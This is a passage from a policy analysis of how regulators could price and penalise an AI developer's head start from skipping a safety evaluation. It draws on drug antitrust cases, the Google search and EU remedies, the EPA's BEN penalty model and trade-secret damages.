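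Something similar may apply when a penalty is too weak to stop a developer from cutting testing short. If the authority takes a fixed share of the developer's gain, the most profitable release date stays the same. A fine that rises steeply with each week of missed testing gives the developer a reason to miss fewer weeks.

### Delayed generic drugs

The closest antitrust parallel to a head start is the delayed generic drug. When generics arrive, the original maker quickly loses most of its sales, so illegally keeping them out for another year gains it most of a year's profit. Suppose a drug earns its maker $60 million a month without generics and $15 million with them. Each month of delay is worth $45 million, so if the two sides in a case disagree by 18 months about when generics would have arrived, $810 million is in dispute. In an AI case, they would argue over when the developer itself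 could lawfully have released its model.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the drug maker Cephalon in 2008, alleging that it had paid four companies more than $200 million in total not to sell copies of Provigil, its drug for sleep disorders, until April 2012. The companies had challenged Provigil's patent, and Cephalon settled with them in 2005 and 2006.

To decide when generics would lawfully have entered the market, a court in such a case has to estimate how the patent dispute would have gone without the payment. The generic makers might have won in court, launched before the case ended and risked having to pay damages, or agreed to an earlier entry date without being paid. A court found Cephalon's patent invalid in 2011, which favoured an early date, but nobody could have been sure of that result in 2006.

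Cephalon's chief executive made the FTC's job easier by saying publicly in 2006 that the deals had brought six more years of protection and $4 billion in sales that no one had expected. An AI regulator should look for the same kind of evidence, since a developer that releases early has probably forecast what the extra weeks are worth.

The Provigil case settled in 2015, nine years after the companies made their deals and shortly before trial, so no court had to decide when generics would have gone on sale without the deals. Teva, one of the four generic makers, had by then bought Cephalon. It agreed to provide $1.2 billion for the wholesalers, pharmacies and insurers that had overpaid, including money it had already promised to settle private lawsuits.

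In the case against AbbVie, a trial judge did determine when a generic would have launched. In 2011 AbbVie's predecessor and a partner sued Teva and Perrigo over their planned generic versions of AndroGel, a testosterone gel. Under US law, even a meritless suit of this kind can delay a generic's approval for up to 30 months. The judge ruled that both suits were shams and found that Perrigo would otherwise have launched in June 2013, about 18 months before it did.

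AbbVie objected that regulators had not rated Perrigo's gel as interchangeable with AndroGel until July 2014, so pharmacists couldn't have substituted it automatically before then. But Perrigo had little reason to press for a rating while a settlement kept it off the market. Because the violation had changed the behaviour of everyone involved, including the regulator, the judge had to work out what each would have done without it. In 2018 he ordered AbbVie and its partner to pay $448 million.

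They never had to pay it. In 2020 an appeals court ruled that only the suit against Perrigo had been a sham, and that the FTC could not use section 13(b) of its governing statute to take profits. That section lets the FTC ask a court for an injunction, and for decades courts had accepted that this included orders to hand over money. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which concerned a payday lender ordered to pay $1.27 billion. An injunction stops future conduct, and section 13(b) does not mention past gains. The FTC dropped the AbbVie case a few months later.

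The FTC can still recover money for consumers under another section, but only for unfair or deceptive practices, not for violations of competition law. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2021 to restore the lost power, but the Senate did not take it up.

State law partly filled the gap. The FTC and seven states sued Martin Shkreli, whose company raised the price of the drug Daraprim to $750 a pill and used its contracts to keep potential generic makers from getting samples and ingredients. In 2022 a federal judge relied on the states' powers to order him to give up $64.6 million. A US state that passed its own AI testing law could give its attorney general a similar power, even if federal agencies had none.

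### The Google Search remedy

Google had led the search market for well over a decade when Judge Amit Mehta in Washington ruled in August 2024 that it had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. It had paid Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and others to make it the default search engine, spending $26.3 billion in 2021 alone. The defaults brought Google more searches, which it used to improve its results. Google handled about nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined.

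In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from exclusive deals for its search engine, Chrome browser and AI apps, and ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. The judgment lasts six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. Google may still pay to be the default, although a later order limited such contracts to one year. Mehta feared banning the payments would badly hurt the companies that relied on them, such as Mozilla. The government had not asked for Google's past profits, and Google paid no fine.

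The government had asked the court to force Google to sell Chrome. Mehta refused, partly because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal contracts and partly because a sale would be risky and disruptive. He also thought AI chatbots had begun to give Google serious competition.

His other reason was that he wasn't convinced the contracts had contributed enough to Google's dominance to justify a break-up. Google had also built an excellent search engine. To prove a violation, the government only had to show that the contracts could reasonably be expected to have helped Google keep its monopoly, not that Google would have lost it without them. For a break-up, Mehta followed the *Microsoft* decision of 2001, in which an appeals court had asked for a clearer causal link between the violation and the firm's dominance.

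This is reasonable, but it rewards a violation that lasts long enough for its gains to become hard to separate from those of the firm's other work. After a decade, nobody can say how much of Google's quality came from good engineering and how much came from data that the defaults brought in. An AI developer that had kept its customers for several years after an early release could make the same argument about its later models. A regulator would have a much better chance of tracing the gain within months of the release.

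Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that the penalties were too weak for the offences. He was responding to a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, who had found that Google's advertising technology business was also an illegal monopoly but had just declined to break it up. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government.

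Both sides have appealed Mehta's ruling. Google wants the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The Justice Department and the states want harsher remedies. The states argue that unless the court bans the default payments, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The states fairly describe what happens when a court stops a violation but leaves the profits with the violator. The two sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal*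 (2026), filed on October 21, still listed no hearing date.

### Sharing data to shrink a lead

The data-sharing order is meant to reduce Google's advantage by requiring the company to give qualified competitors part of its web index and some records of what users searched for and clicked on. A rival that can learn from those records can improve its results without first winning Google's users. Mehta had to decide which data the violation had helped Google collect, but he did not have to calculate how much Google had earned from it.

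The two-firm race shows what such a remedy might add to a penalty. The early firm there kept 80% of the later market, and taking its first-period profit failed to deter a firm whose rival was also rushing, even when the authority caught every violation. Now suppose that the law also makes any firm that skipped its test share what it learned from its early users, so that it keeps less of the market. With the other numbers unchanged, a firm facing a rushing rival gains

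1.8 × (k − 0.5) − 0.1 − 0.3

by rushing too, where k is the early firm's share of the later market, 0.1 is its part of the early loss and 0.3 is the average penalty. The gain disappears once k falls below about 72%. Without the penalty, k would have to fall below about 56%. A fairly modest reduction in the lead could therefore make up for a penalty that covers only the early profit.

Sharing data is harder in AI because users' conversations are private, and removing everything that identifies a person may also remove much of what makes the data useful. Better data could also help a rival speed up, which is a problem if the purpose is to slow the race. An order to share the model itself might spread the abilities that the skipped test should have checked. Shared data would also do little to move customers who stay out of habit or because switching is a nuisance.

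It would also have to happen quickly. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that the search remedies took effect in February 2026, but by May Google had not had to hand over any data. A technical committee still had to settle the licence terms and privacy safeguards, and nobody had decided which companies counted as competitors. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has since accused the government of demanding measures beyond the judge's order. Each leading developer on OpenRouter stayed on top for about four months in 2025, so a remedy this slow would arrive after the lead had changed several times.

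### The EU's fines on Google

The European Commission has relied much more on money. It has fined Google four times for abusing a dominant position.

| Year | Conduct | Fine | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Favouring its own shopping service in search results | €2.42bn | Upheld in 2024 |
| 2018 | Tying its search engine and Chrome to Android phones | €4.34bn | Cut to €4.13bn in 2022 |
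| 2019 | Restricting rivals' search advertisements on other websites | €1.49bn | Annulled in 2024 |
| 2025 | Favouring its own advertising exchange | €2.95bn | – |

The 2025 fine made up most of the $4.5 billion in antitrust fines that the Commission imposed that year, according to A&O Shearman's *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026). US authorities imposed $1.6 million.

The Android case is the most like the American one because it also concerned how Google got its search engine onto phones. The Commission based the fine on Google's revenue from search advertisements on Android devices in Europe and did not estimate what the violation had earned. The fine was less than half the maximum under the 10% cap and less than a fifth of the $26.3 billion that Google paid worldwide for default positions in 2021. Google presumably expected to earn more from the defaults than it paid for them,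 so the payments give a rough idea of what being the default is worth. However, they cover more countries and devices than the fine did, and Google gained some of that value lawfully.

Google changed its contracts after the 2018 decision and later let people setting up a new Android phone in Europe choose their search engine, but few switched. StatCounter, which estimates market shares from visits to websites, put Google above 90% of European searches in 2018 and at roughly 90% in 2025. This is what one would expect if a penalty takes some of the money a company earned from its lead without reducing the lead. It doesn't prove that the fine was too small, because people may prefer Google, and a fine punishes past conduct without giving users a new reason to switch.

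The Commission can also order a firm to change how it operates, but it rarely tries to recreate the market that would have existed without the violation, because it would first have to work out what that market looked like. In *Effective enforcement of antitrust proceedings* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC proposes that EU law explicitly mention "restorative remedies". For an AI developer, such a remedy might mean withdrawing the untested model until it passes testing, or delaying the developer's next release for as long as the last one came early. The authority would then have to estimate only how long the head start was, not how much money it was worth.

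## Pollution: the US attempt to price a violator's competitive advantage

Antitrust authorities often take years to estimate a single violator's gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to base ordinary pollution fines on the violator's gain, so it needed a quicker method. It built a computer model that calculates how much money a violator saved. It also tried to put a price on the customers and time a violator gained, but concluded that no general model could do that.

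### Taking back what the violator saved

Since 1978, the EPA has based fines under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act on the violator's gain. Its policy, explained in the Federal Register (2005), is that a fine should take back at least the economic benefit of the violation. Staff estimate that benefit, add a "gravity component" for the seriousness of the violation, and adjust the total for factors such as past violations and ability to pay. The EPA noted that it needs the gravity component for deterrence, because taking back only the benefit, as disgorgement does, would leave a violator no worse off.

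Since 1984 the EPA has calculated the benefit with a model called BEN, mainly for use in settlements. BEN compares what a firm spent on pollution control, and when, with what it would have spent by complying on time. It needs only a few inputs, such as the cost of the equipment and the dates when the violation began and ended.

Suppose a factory bought $10 million of wastewater treatment equipment three years late, and the equipment costs $1 million a year to run. For simplicity, this example uses an interest rate of 8% and leaves out tax and inflation, although BEN includes both.

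The factory had to set aside only $7.94 million at the start to have $10 million three years later, because 7.94 × 1.08³ = 10, so the delay was worth $2.06 million. The factory also avoided three years of running costs. If each payment was due at the end of the year, those costs were worth 1/1.08 + 1/1.08² + 1/1.08³ = $2.58 million at the start.

| Benefit | Value at the start | Value three years later |
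|---|---|---|
| Buying the equipment late | $2.06m | $2.60m |
| Not paying the running costs | $2.58m | $3.25m |
| Total | $4.64m | $5.84m |

BEN adds interest up to the date of payment, so a factory that pays after three years owes $5.8 million plus the gravity component.

The choice of interest rate can decide whether a violation pays. The EPA uses the average return that a firm has to pay its lenders and shareholders, because the firm would otherwise have to raise money at that rate. Some commenters wanted the much lower rate on US Treasury bills. In the EPA's own example, a company buys $10 million of equipment one year late, which is worth $519,767 to it at the start. If the EPA charges 10% interest, the company pays $571,744 a year later and is no better off. At a Treasury rate of 2.6%, it pays $533,281 and comes out about $35,000 ahead in today's money. (The notice says $48,480, but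 its own figures give the lower number.)

An AI developer would gain more from a low interest rate because the sums are larger and the cases may be slow. Suppose a developer gains $200 million and pays it back seven years later, about as long as the Spartan securities case took. At 2.6% interest, it would pay $239 million. If the firm's capital costs 10% a year, that payment is worth $123 million at the time of the gain, so the firm would keep more than a third of what it gained.

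### What BEN leaves out

BEN assumes that a violator would have earned the same revenue if it had complied. This is reasonable for a steelworks that sells the same steel whether or not it filters its smoke, but not for an AI developer that skips an evaluation to release sooner.

In the running example, BEN would calculate the developer's gain as the $5 million cost of the evaluation plus interest, not $200 million. If the developer had released its model first and run the evaluation three months late, BEN would count the $5 million as a delayed cost. At 8%, that delay is worth about $95,000, but the early release would still have brought in $195 million.

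The EPA was aware of this gap. It used the term "illegal competitive advantage" for any gain beyond delayed or avoided costs. One of its examples was selling the banned pesticide DDT on the black market, where no amount of spending on pollution control would have made the sales legal. In a 2003 white paper, it named four kinds of case:

- The violator gains market share.
- The violator sells a prohibited product or service.
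- The violator starts building or operating before the government approves.
- The violator operates at a higher capacity than it should have.

An AI developer that releases a model before a required evaluation starts operating too early, and may gain market share as a result.

After two rounds of public comment, the EPA announced in August 2005 that a general model of these gains was not feasible. Without BEN's assumption about revenue, staff would have to study each violator's business records and market. The EPA said it would still pursue such gains, but case by case.

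### Measuring the change in profit

The EPA had also asked its Science Advisory Board, a group of outside experts, to review the white paper. A panel of economists replied in September 2005 with *An Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage (ICA) Economic Benefit (EB) Advisory*. They found the four categories unhelpful and recommended simply asking how much the violation had increased the firm's profit.

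The panel thought gains in market share would be especially hard to prove. The EPA would have to estimate what the firm's share would otherwise have been, which nobody had observed, and then show that the violation explained the difference. Extra share also has no value unless it increases profit. The panel doubted that polluters gained much share, because pollution control is usually a small part of a firm's costs, so skipping it doesn't let the firm undercut its rivals for long. That doubt applies less to AI, where a developer gains customers by being early and doesn't need to be cheaper.

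Even for ordinary factories, avoided costs can differ from the true gain. Suppose a factory saves $10 a unit by dumping its waste, and therefore makes 1,000 units instead of 800. Its avoided costs are $10,000. But if it had treated its waste, it would have lost money on the last 200 units, so it wouldn't have made them. If those losses would have ranged evenly from zero to $10 a unit, the factory earned an average of $5 on each by dumping. Its gain is $8,000 on the first 800 units and $1,000 on the rest, or $9,000 in total.

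In a market with only a few firms, avoided costs can understate a violator's gain, because rivals react to the violation. Suppose two firms each have costs of $40 a unit, and the price is $100 minus $1 for each unit the two sell in total. If each chooses its output to maximise its own profit, each sells 20 units and earns $400. One firm then breaks the law and cuts its costs to $34 a unit. It expands to 24 units, its rival cuts back to 18, and the violator earns $576. It has gained $176, but its avoided costs are only 24 × $6 = $144, because they leave out the benefit of its rival's lower output.

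The panel noted that other standard models of competition between a few firms give the opposite result. It therefore recommended no standard method for such markets and warned that any estimate would be hard to defend in court. Frontier AI also has only a few large firms, so a regulator would face the same choice between economic models.

The panel suggested that the EPA first ask whether the violation increased sales. If it didn't, BEN is enough. If it did, the EPA should ask whether the firm could have made the extra sales legally by spending more on compliance. If so, the cost of that extra compliance may be a good enough estimate of the gain.

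Developers could use this last question to argue for a much smaller penalty. Suppose a developer could have finished the three-month evaluation by the same release date if it had started earlier and spent $30 million on extra testers and computing power. It could then have gained its entire head start lawfully, so the violation saved it only $30 million. To claim the full $200 million, a regulator would have to show that the developer couldn't have sped up the evaluation. Some evaluations do seem to need time, as GPT-4's testers found.

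### Pricing a head start

The EPA Science Advisory Board panel compared starting before approval to selling an illegal product, because every sale before the approval date is unlawful. But starting early can also increase sales after that date. In the panel's example, a company starts six months early in a business where it takes a year to reach full sales. The head start affects its sales until a company that waited for approval would have reached full sales.

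Suppose full sales are $10 million a month and the company approaches them at a steady rate.

| Months after the illegal start | Actual sales | Sales after a lawful start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | $15m | $0 | $15m |
| 7–12 | $45m | $15m | $30m |
| 13–18 | $60m | $45m | $15m |
| Total | $120m | $60m | $60m |

A regulator that counted only the six unlawful months would miss three-quarters of the extra sales. AI models reach their market faster. Use of a new model on OpenRouter levelled off within a few weeks, so a similar calculation would extend the period counted by weeks rather than a year.

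The panel was much more sceptical of claims that a head start had permanently changed market share, which it thought would probably be "too speculative to withstand scrutiny". In the running example, $135 million of the $200 million comes from lasting market share, so a regulator following this advice might leave out most of the gain.

The panel agreed that later profits are part of the gain. It discussed a company that painted car parts and broke pollution rules to fill an unexpectedly large order from Chrysler. If filling the order helped the company keep Chrysler as a customer, the profit from Chrysler's future orders was part of its gain. Because those orders were hard to predict, the panel suggested instead estimating what it would have cost to fill the first order lawfully if the company had had enough notice.

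An AI regulator might have better evidence than the EPA did in 2005. A developer's records would show which customers joined during the head start and how much each has spent since. They wouldn't show which of those customers would have joined anyway, but the regulator could compare the group with customers who joined after earlier, lawful releases. Courts have also put a price on lead time in trade-secret cases.

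### Expected or actual profit

A violation can also fail to make money. The panel gave the example of a company that illegally builds on a wetland to start a business that proves unprofitable. A fine based on actual profit would be zero, even though the company presumably broke the law because it expected to make money.

The panel couldn't agree on a general rule for when to use expected profit. It suggested that the EPA might find that figure in the business plan that executives gave the board, or estimate it from the average profit of similar ventures. It also warned against picking whichever method gave the larger fine.

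Basing penalties on expected profit would help with AI developers that lose money on an early release. But, as in the two-firm race, the penalty would have to be a larger multiple of expected profit than of actual profit.

### Estimating the chance of detection

The panel's broadest criticism was that the EPA's formula ignored the chance of catching violators. It recommended dividing the base fine by a rough estimate of that chance for each type of violation. It cited an estimate that fines for certain consumer frauds should be about four times the harm. For large oil spills, researchers had estimated an 87% chance that someone noticed the spill, and the Coast Guard could trace about 70% of the noticed spills to a source. That makes the chance of punishment about 60% and the multiple about 1.7.

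The estimate for oil spills came from a method that biologists use to count animals. An AI regulator could try it if it had two separate ways of finding violations. Suppose inspectors find 30 skipped evaluations and whistleblowers report 20, of which 10 are the same. The inspectors found half of the cases that the whistleblowers reported, so they probably found about half of all cases, which puts the total at about 60. Together the two sources found 40, so the chance of detection is about two-thirds.

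If the inspectors act on the whistleblowers' tips, the two lists overlap too much and the regulator underestimates how many violations it missed. With only a few frontier developers, the numbers might also be too small for a reliable estimate. But even a rough estimate would be better than the guesses behind most penalty multiples.

The panel recognised that a fine of several times the gain might seem unfair. It thought that where detection was so unlikely, the EPA should look for ways to catch more violators.

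The EPA already rewarded firms that reported themselves. A firm that promptly disclosed and corrected a violation paid the amount BEN calculated, without the gravity component. An AI regulator should be careful about copying this, because a developer could release its model, run the evaluation three months later, report itself and pay about $95,000.

### What the EPA does now

BEN still does not cover illegal competitive advantage. An archived page from 2008, EPA's *Enforcement Economic Models*, said that none of the agency's models did. EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models* offers a 2024 version of BEN for delayed and avoided costs. *EcBen and BEN Model 2021* (2022), a set of slides published by NEWMOA, an association of state waste officials in the north-eastern US, calls the gains from such an advantage "wrongful profits" and places them outside the model. Cases with large gains in revenue,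 such as Volkswagen's sale of diesel cars rigged to pass emissions tests, therefore need separate analysis.

The panel's advice on detection doesn't seem to have become central to the policy either. In a rule that took effect in January 2025, the EPA gave examples of what its staff consider when setting fines. The examples included the seriousness of the violation, efforts to comply, economic benefit and ability to pay, but not the chance of detection.

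BEN is partly encouraging for an AI regulator. People with little training in finance can use it to calculate avoided costs consistently, and the EPA has used it for four decades. But avoided cost is only $5 million of the $200 million gain in the example. A regulator that could prove only the avoided cost would have to multiply it by 40 to match the gain if detection were certain, and by 160 if the chance of detection were 25%.

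### Should the fine follow harm instead?

The panel also wanted the EPA to consider basing some fines on harm. It gave the example of a firm that saves $100 by not installing a safety valve and then spills 10,000 gallons of oil on a sensitive coast. A fine based on the $100 would be too small.

The panel said the size of the fine should depend on the law's purpose. If society wants firms to pollute only when the benefits exceed the harm, the fine should be the harm divided by the chance of punishment. If the aim is to stop every violation, the fine should be the firm's gain divided by that chance. The panel acknowledged that many pollution laws seem to have the second aim.

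The EPA had already rejected a proposal to charge violators the smaller of their gain and the harm they caused. Under that rule, any firm that expected to gain more than the harm it caused would have had a reason to break the law, and firms that complied would have been at a disadvantage.

Polinsky and Shavell make the main argument for basing penalties on harm rather than gain. When a penalty is set by the violator's gain, even a small underestimate can leave a very harmful act profitable. A small error in estimating the harm rarely matters when the harm is much larger than the gain, because the penalty still exceeds what the violator gained.

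A simulation tested this with a population of one million people. Each person could commit an act with a gain between $1 and $100 and a harm in the same range. The law punished acts that seemed to do more harm than good. With no errors, the acts people committed produced a net social benefit of $16.7 million.

| Largest error in the gain | Largest error in the harm | Loss if people pay the gain | Loss if people pay the harm |
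|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 32% | Less than 1% |
| $1 | $25 | 35% | 4% |

The 32% loss is so large because people in the simulation know the court's error in advance. The court underestimates the gain by a dollar in about a third of cases, and everyone in those cases commits the act for a one-dollar profit. BEN creates a similar problem for gains in revenue, because any firm can download it and work out beforehand which gains it leaves out.

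However, the simulated fine equals the estimated gain. When the court's error is at most a dollar, it never estimates a gain at less than half its true value, so doubling the fine would deter everyone it found liable. If punishment is certain, a double fine deters when the court underestimates the gain by up to half, and a fourfold fine when it underestimates the gain by up to three-quarters.

A multiple set to make up for imperfect detection has no such room for error. At a 25% chance of punishment, the multiple needs to be four, but it rises to five if the court underestimates the gain by 20%. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a fine set at the gain plus a margin might even be better than one based on harm, because litigation is expensive. They cite an estimate that injury lawsuits, apart from those over car accidents, cost nearly a dollar in legal expenses for every dollar the defendant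 pays. Smaller sums would probably cost less to fight over.

The simulation also counts every dollar a violator gains as a benefit to society, which is misleading in a race. Suppose $195 million of the developer's $200 million gain would otherwise have gone to its rivals, and skipping the test created a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage. Ignoring any benefit to customers from getting the model sooner, society saved the $5 million cost of the test and took on $10 million of expected damage. A fine that averages $10 million would match that damage but leave the developer $190 million ahead. A court could count the rivals' losses as harm, but it would then have to estimate market shares after all.

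### Harm that hasn't happened or is too large to pay for

A skipped evaluation may have hurt nobody by the time a regulator discovers it. For breaches of safety rules, the EPA Science Advisory Board panel recommended basing the fine on the expected harm, since nobody can know in advance how bad a spill will be. Past spills help to estimate the risk from oil tankers, but the best evidence of a new AI model's risk might have come from the skipped evaluation. The regulator could run it later, but the result may still be of little use in estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

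The opposite problem is harm that no firm could pay for. Suppose a developer can pay at most $50 billion. It gains $2 billion by skipping a test, which creates a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, five times the gain. But the developer expects to pay only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so it skips the test.

A gain-based fine for skipping the test could deter this developer. With a 25% chance of punishment, the fine would have to be $8 billion, which the developer could pay. Gain-based fines exceed what a firm can pay only when the gain is very large relative to the firm's resources or when detection is very unlikely.

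### Developers who think their models are safe

Making AI developers pay for the damage they cause can fail to prevent risky releases, even if the developers have unlimited money. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a single developer that can release a model to everyone or first try it on a limited group of users. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, the developer makes the right choice when it is charged for all the damage. If the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, it expects to pay less than the regulator expects it to, and releases the model too widely.

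Suppose releasing an untested model would earn its developer $500 million but might cause $10 billion in damage. The regulator puts the chance of that damage at 10%, so the expected harm is $1 billion and the developer should wait. The developer, perhaps sincerely, puts the chance at 1%, so it expects to pay $100 million and releases the model. Developers who worry less about the risks are also more likely to rush.

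The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance, based on the harm the regulator expects. In the model, this works only if the regulator also knows what the developer believes. The developer would bear some of the damage itself, and an optimistic developer underestimates that part too. An optimistic developer also expects the trial to go well, so it wants to include too many users. The regulator could adjust the tax for the developer's beliefs, but more pessimistic developers would then pay less, so every developer would have a reason to claim to be pessimistic.

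Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators limit the first release of a risky model, then approve or withdraw the model after seeing the results. Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Guerreiro and colleagues describe that restriction as a way to learn about the risks before a wider release.

When Guerreiro and colleagues cap what the developer can pay at its revenue in each period, charging for damage fails even if everyone agrees about the risks, because the developer ignores any damage beyond the cap. Approval still works because it doesn't depend on collecting money after a disaster. They add that a court may be unable to trace damage to a particular model.

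The paper's main analysis assumes that developers obey the limits on release, but an appendix describes a tax that would lead them to make the same choices. A developer that releases to the approved number of users pays nothing. One that departs from that number during the trial loses all its revenue from the period, plus the later revenue it could expect because of what it learned. This is close to a profit-based penalty, and it works even on a developer that sees no danger, because that developer still wants to keep its revenue.

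The tax is harsher than disgorgement because it takes revenue without deducting costs or what the developer would have earned lawfully. The regulator has to estimate the later revenue, but it can safely overestimate because a developer that complies pays nothing. The result also depends on the regulator seeing every release and knowing how large the trial should be. Since the model has only one developer, it leaves out the fear of losing customers to a rival, which is why confiscating early profits wasn't enough in the two-firm race.

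## Trade secrets: how courts value a wrongful head start

A trade secret is valuable information that a firm keeps confidential, such as a design or source code. A firm that steals one can reach the market sooner than its own research would have allowed, so courts regularly have to decide how much time the firm gained and what that time was worth. An AI regulator would face nearly the same questions about a developer that skipped a safety evaluation.

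### Calculating the gain from a head start

Suppose a firm steals a rival's design and starts selling its own version on January 1. A court estimates when the firm could have started lawfully, either by developing the product independently or by buying the rival's product and taking it apart to see how it worked (reverse engineering, which is legal). The court bases this estimate on evidence such as the firm's experience and the state of its own project. If the estimated date is May 1, the head start is four months.

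The court then takes the profit from those months. If the firm earned $30 million a month that it would not otherwise have earned, that comes to $120 million.

Some later profit may also come from the early start. Suppose that on May 1 the firm has five percentage points more of the market than it would have had if it had entered lawfully, and the whole market yields $200 million a month in profit. The extra share is worth $10 million a month at first. If it shrinks steadily to nothing over two years, it brings in an average of $5 million a month, which adds another $120 million.

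| Time until the extra share disappears | Later profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $120m |
| 6 months | $30m | $150m |
| 1 year | $60m | $180m |
| 2 years | $120m | $240m |
| 4 years | $240m | $360m |
| No fading, counted for 5 years | $600m | $720m |

The later profit is also proportional to market size, so in a market twice as large the two-year total would be $360 million.

Finally, the court subtracts any profit that came from other causes. If the firm can show that a quarter of its extra share came from a low price it would have charged anyway, the later profit falls from $120 million to $90 million and the total falls to $210 million.

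### Seventeen years over a light sensor

Texas Advanced Optoelectronic Solutions (TAOS) made sensors that adjust a screen's brightness to the light around it. In the summer of 2004 it showed a confidential design to a competitor, Intersil, during merger talks. The talks failed, and Intersil put the design into its own sensors. In 2015 a jury ordered Intersil to hand over $48.8 million in profit from sales between 2006 and 2014.

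The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, cancelled the award in *Texas Advanced Optoelectronic Solutions, Inc. v. Renesas Electronics America, Inc.* (2018). More than 90% of the award came from sales after 2007 by Intersil, which was later renamed Renesas. By then the design was no longer secret, because TAOS had started selling its own sensor in 2005 and Intersil had reverse-engineered it by January 2006. The court held that Intersil owed profits only for its head start, which ended once Intersil could have learned the design lawfully and built it into its own products.

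When the case came back, the same court set the dates of the head start, as Crouch (2025) explains in *Federal Circuit on Trade Secret Remedies in AMS-OSRAM v. Renesas*. It ruled that Intersil could have learned the design by the end of February 2005, since reverse engineering would have taken about a week. Intersil argued that it would then have needed only seven months to use the design. The court accepted 26 months because Intersil had little experience with such sensors and lagged far behind its competitors. A less capable firm therefore pays for a longer head start.

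The 26-month head start, counted from February 2005, ended in late April 2007. Intersil won a contract in September 2006 to supply Apple's iPod, but it didn't start selling to Apple until June 2007. The court still took the $8.5 million profit from those sales, because Intersil had won Apple's approval during the head start.

This precedent helps a regulator that wants to count a lasting lead. If a large business signs a two-year contract with an AI developer during the head start, the regulator could claim the profit from the whole contract. The reasoning is weaker for customers who pay by the token and can leave at any time, since they choose the developer again every month.

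Intersil also had to pay $17.1 million in exemplary damages, an extra sum meant to punish, which brought the total to three times its gain. The case ended after 17 years in an agreed judgment of $51.7 million, according to Munck Wilson Mandala, the winning side's law firm. That judgment is much larger than the earlier total partly because TAOS had also won damages for breach of contract on other products.

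### Development costs the violator avoided

A firm can use a stolen secret without making a profit that a court can take. The secret's owner may then ask for the development costs that the firm avoided, but US appeals courts disagree about when an owner can recover them.

Syntel was a subcontractor working on Facets, TriZetto's health-insurance software. A jury found that Syntel had misused TriZetto's secrets and awarded TriZetto about $285 million for the development costs Syntel had avoided. In 2023 the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, upheld the finding but cancelled the award. It held that an owner can't collect avoided costs on top of its lost profits without evidence of further harm, according to Gibson Dunn's *Second Circuit Rules on Trade Secret Specificity and Unjust Enrichment* (2023). The evidence didn't show that the secrets had lost value, as Drab and Peschel (2023)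 note in *Second Circuit Narrows Defend Trade Secrets Act Remedies*.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, took the opposite view in *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Tata Consultancy Services Limited* (2025). Tata had used Computer Sciences' confidential code and manuals to win a $2.6 billion contract with an insurer and to develop competing software. The court upheld $56 million in avoided costs and $112 million in exemplary damages. Tata asked the Supreme Court to decide whether an owner must show harm beyond its actual loss. On June 15, 2026, the Court declined to hear the case, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Eleven days earlier, it had rejected a similar requirement for the SEC in *Sripetch*. Whether a trade-secret owner must show such harm still depends on where it sues.

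Tata's total of $168 million was again three times the gain, the most that the federal trade-secrets statute allows. By Becker's condition, a penalty of that size deters theft only if courts punish at least a third of thefts. The actual share may well be lower, since Computer Sciences found its proof when someone mistakenly copied one of its employees into a Tata email chain.

Avoided cost would leave out most of what a developer gains by skipping an AI evaluation, just as it leaves out most of the gain in the EPA's calculations. The developer saves only the cost of the test, whereas a firm that steals a design can save years of research.

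### Separating the violation from the firm's own work

Hytera, a Chinese company, spent years failing to build a digital two-way radio. It then hired three Motorola engineers in Malaysia, two of whom downloaded more than 10,000 of Motorola's documents. Between 2010 and 2014 it launched radios that worked just like Motorola's. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled on the damages in 2024.

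The statute entitled Motorola to the larger of two sums:

- Hytera's profits from the theft, which were $135.8 million.
- Motorola's lost profits of $86.2 million plus Hytera's avoided research costs of $73.6 million, or $159.8 million in total.

The trial judge ordered Hytera to hand over all its profit from the infringing radios, because none of them would have worked without Motorola's code. Hytera argued that it had earned part of the profit through its own work. It said it was the first to sell such a radio with a colour screen, had better dealers, and charged about 12% less for its other radios.

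The appeals court held that Hytera should have had the chance to make this argument. A violation can be necessary for all of a firm's profit without being the only cause of it. The court relied on a 1940 case about *Letty Lynton*, a film that MGM based on a play without permission. The film could not have existed without the play, but audiences also came for the stars, so the Supreme Court let the playwright have only 20% of the profit.

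This didn't help Hytera. Motorola could have claimed the $159.8 million, which the court would not have had to divide, so the smaller award of $135.8 million stood, along with $271.6 million in punitive damages.

The *Letty Lynton* rule could badly weaken a penalty on an AI developer. Suppose a developer gained $240 million from an early release, as in the two-year case above, and a court credits 60% of that to the developer's talented engineers. The court would then take only $96 million, leaving the developer $144 million ahead even if punishment is certain. The head-start calculation already accounts for the engineers' talent by leaving the developer all the profit it would have earned after a lawful release, so a second deduction counts the same talent twice. An AI statute could prevent this by letting developers deduct only what they would have earned without the violation.

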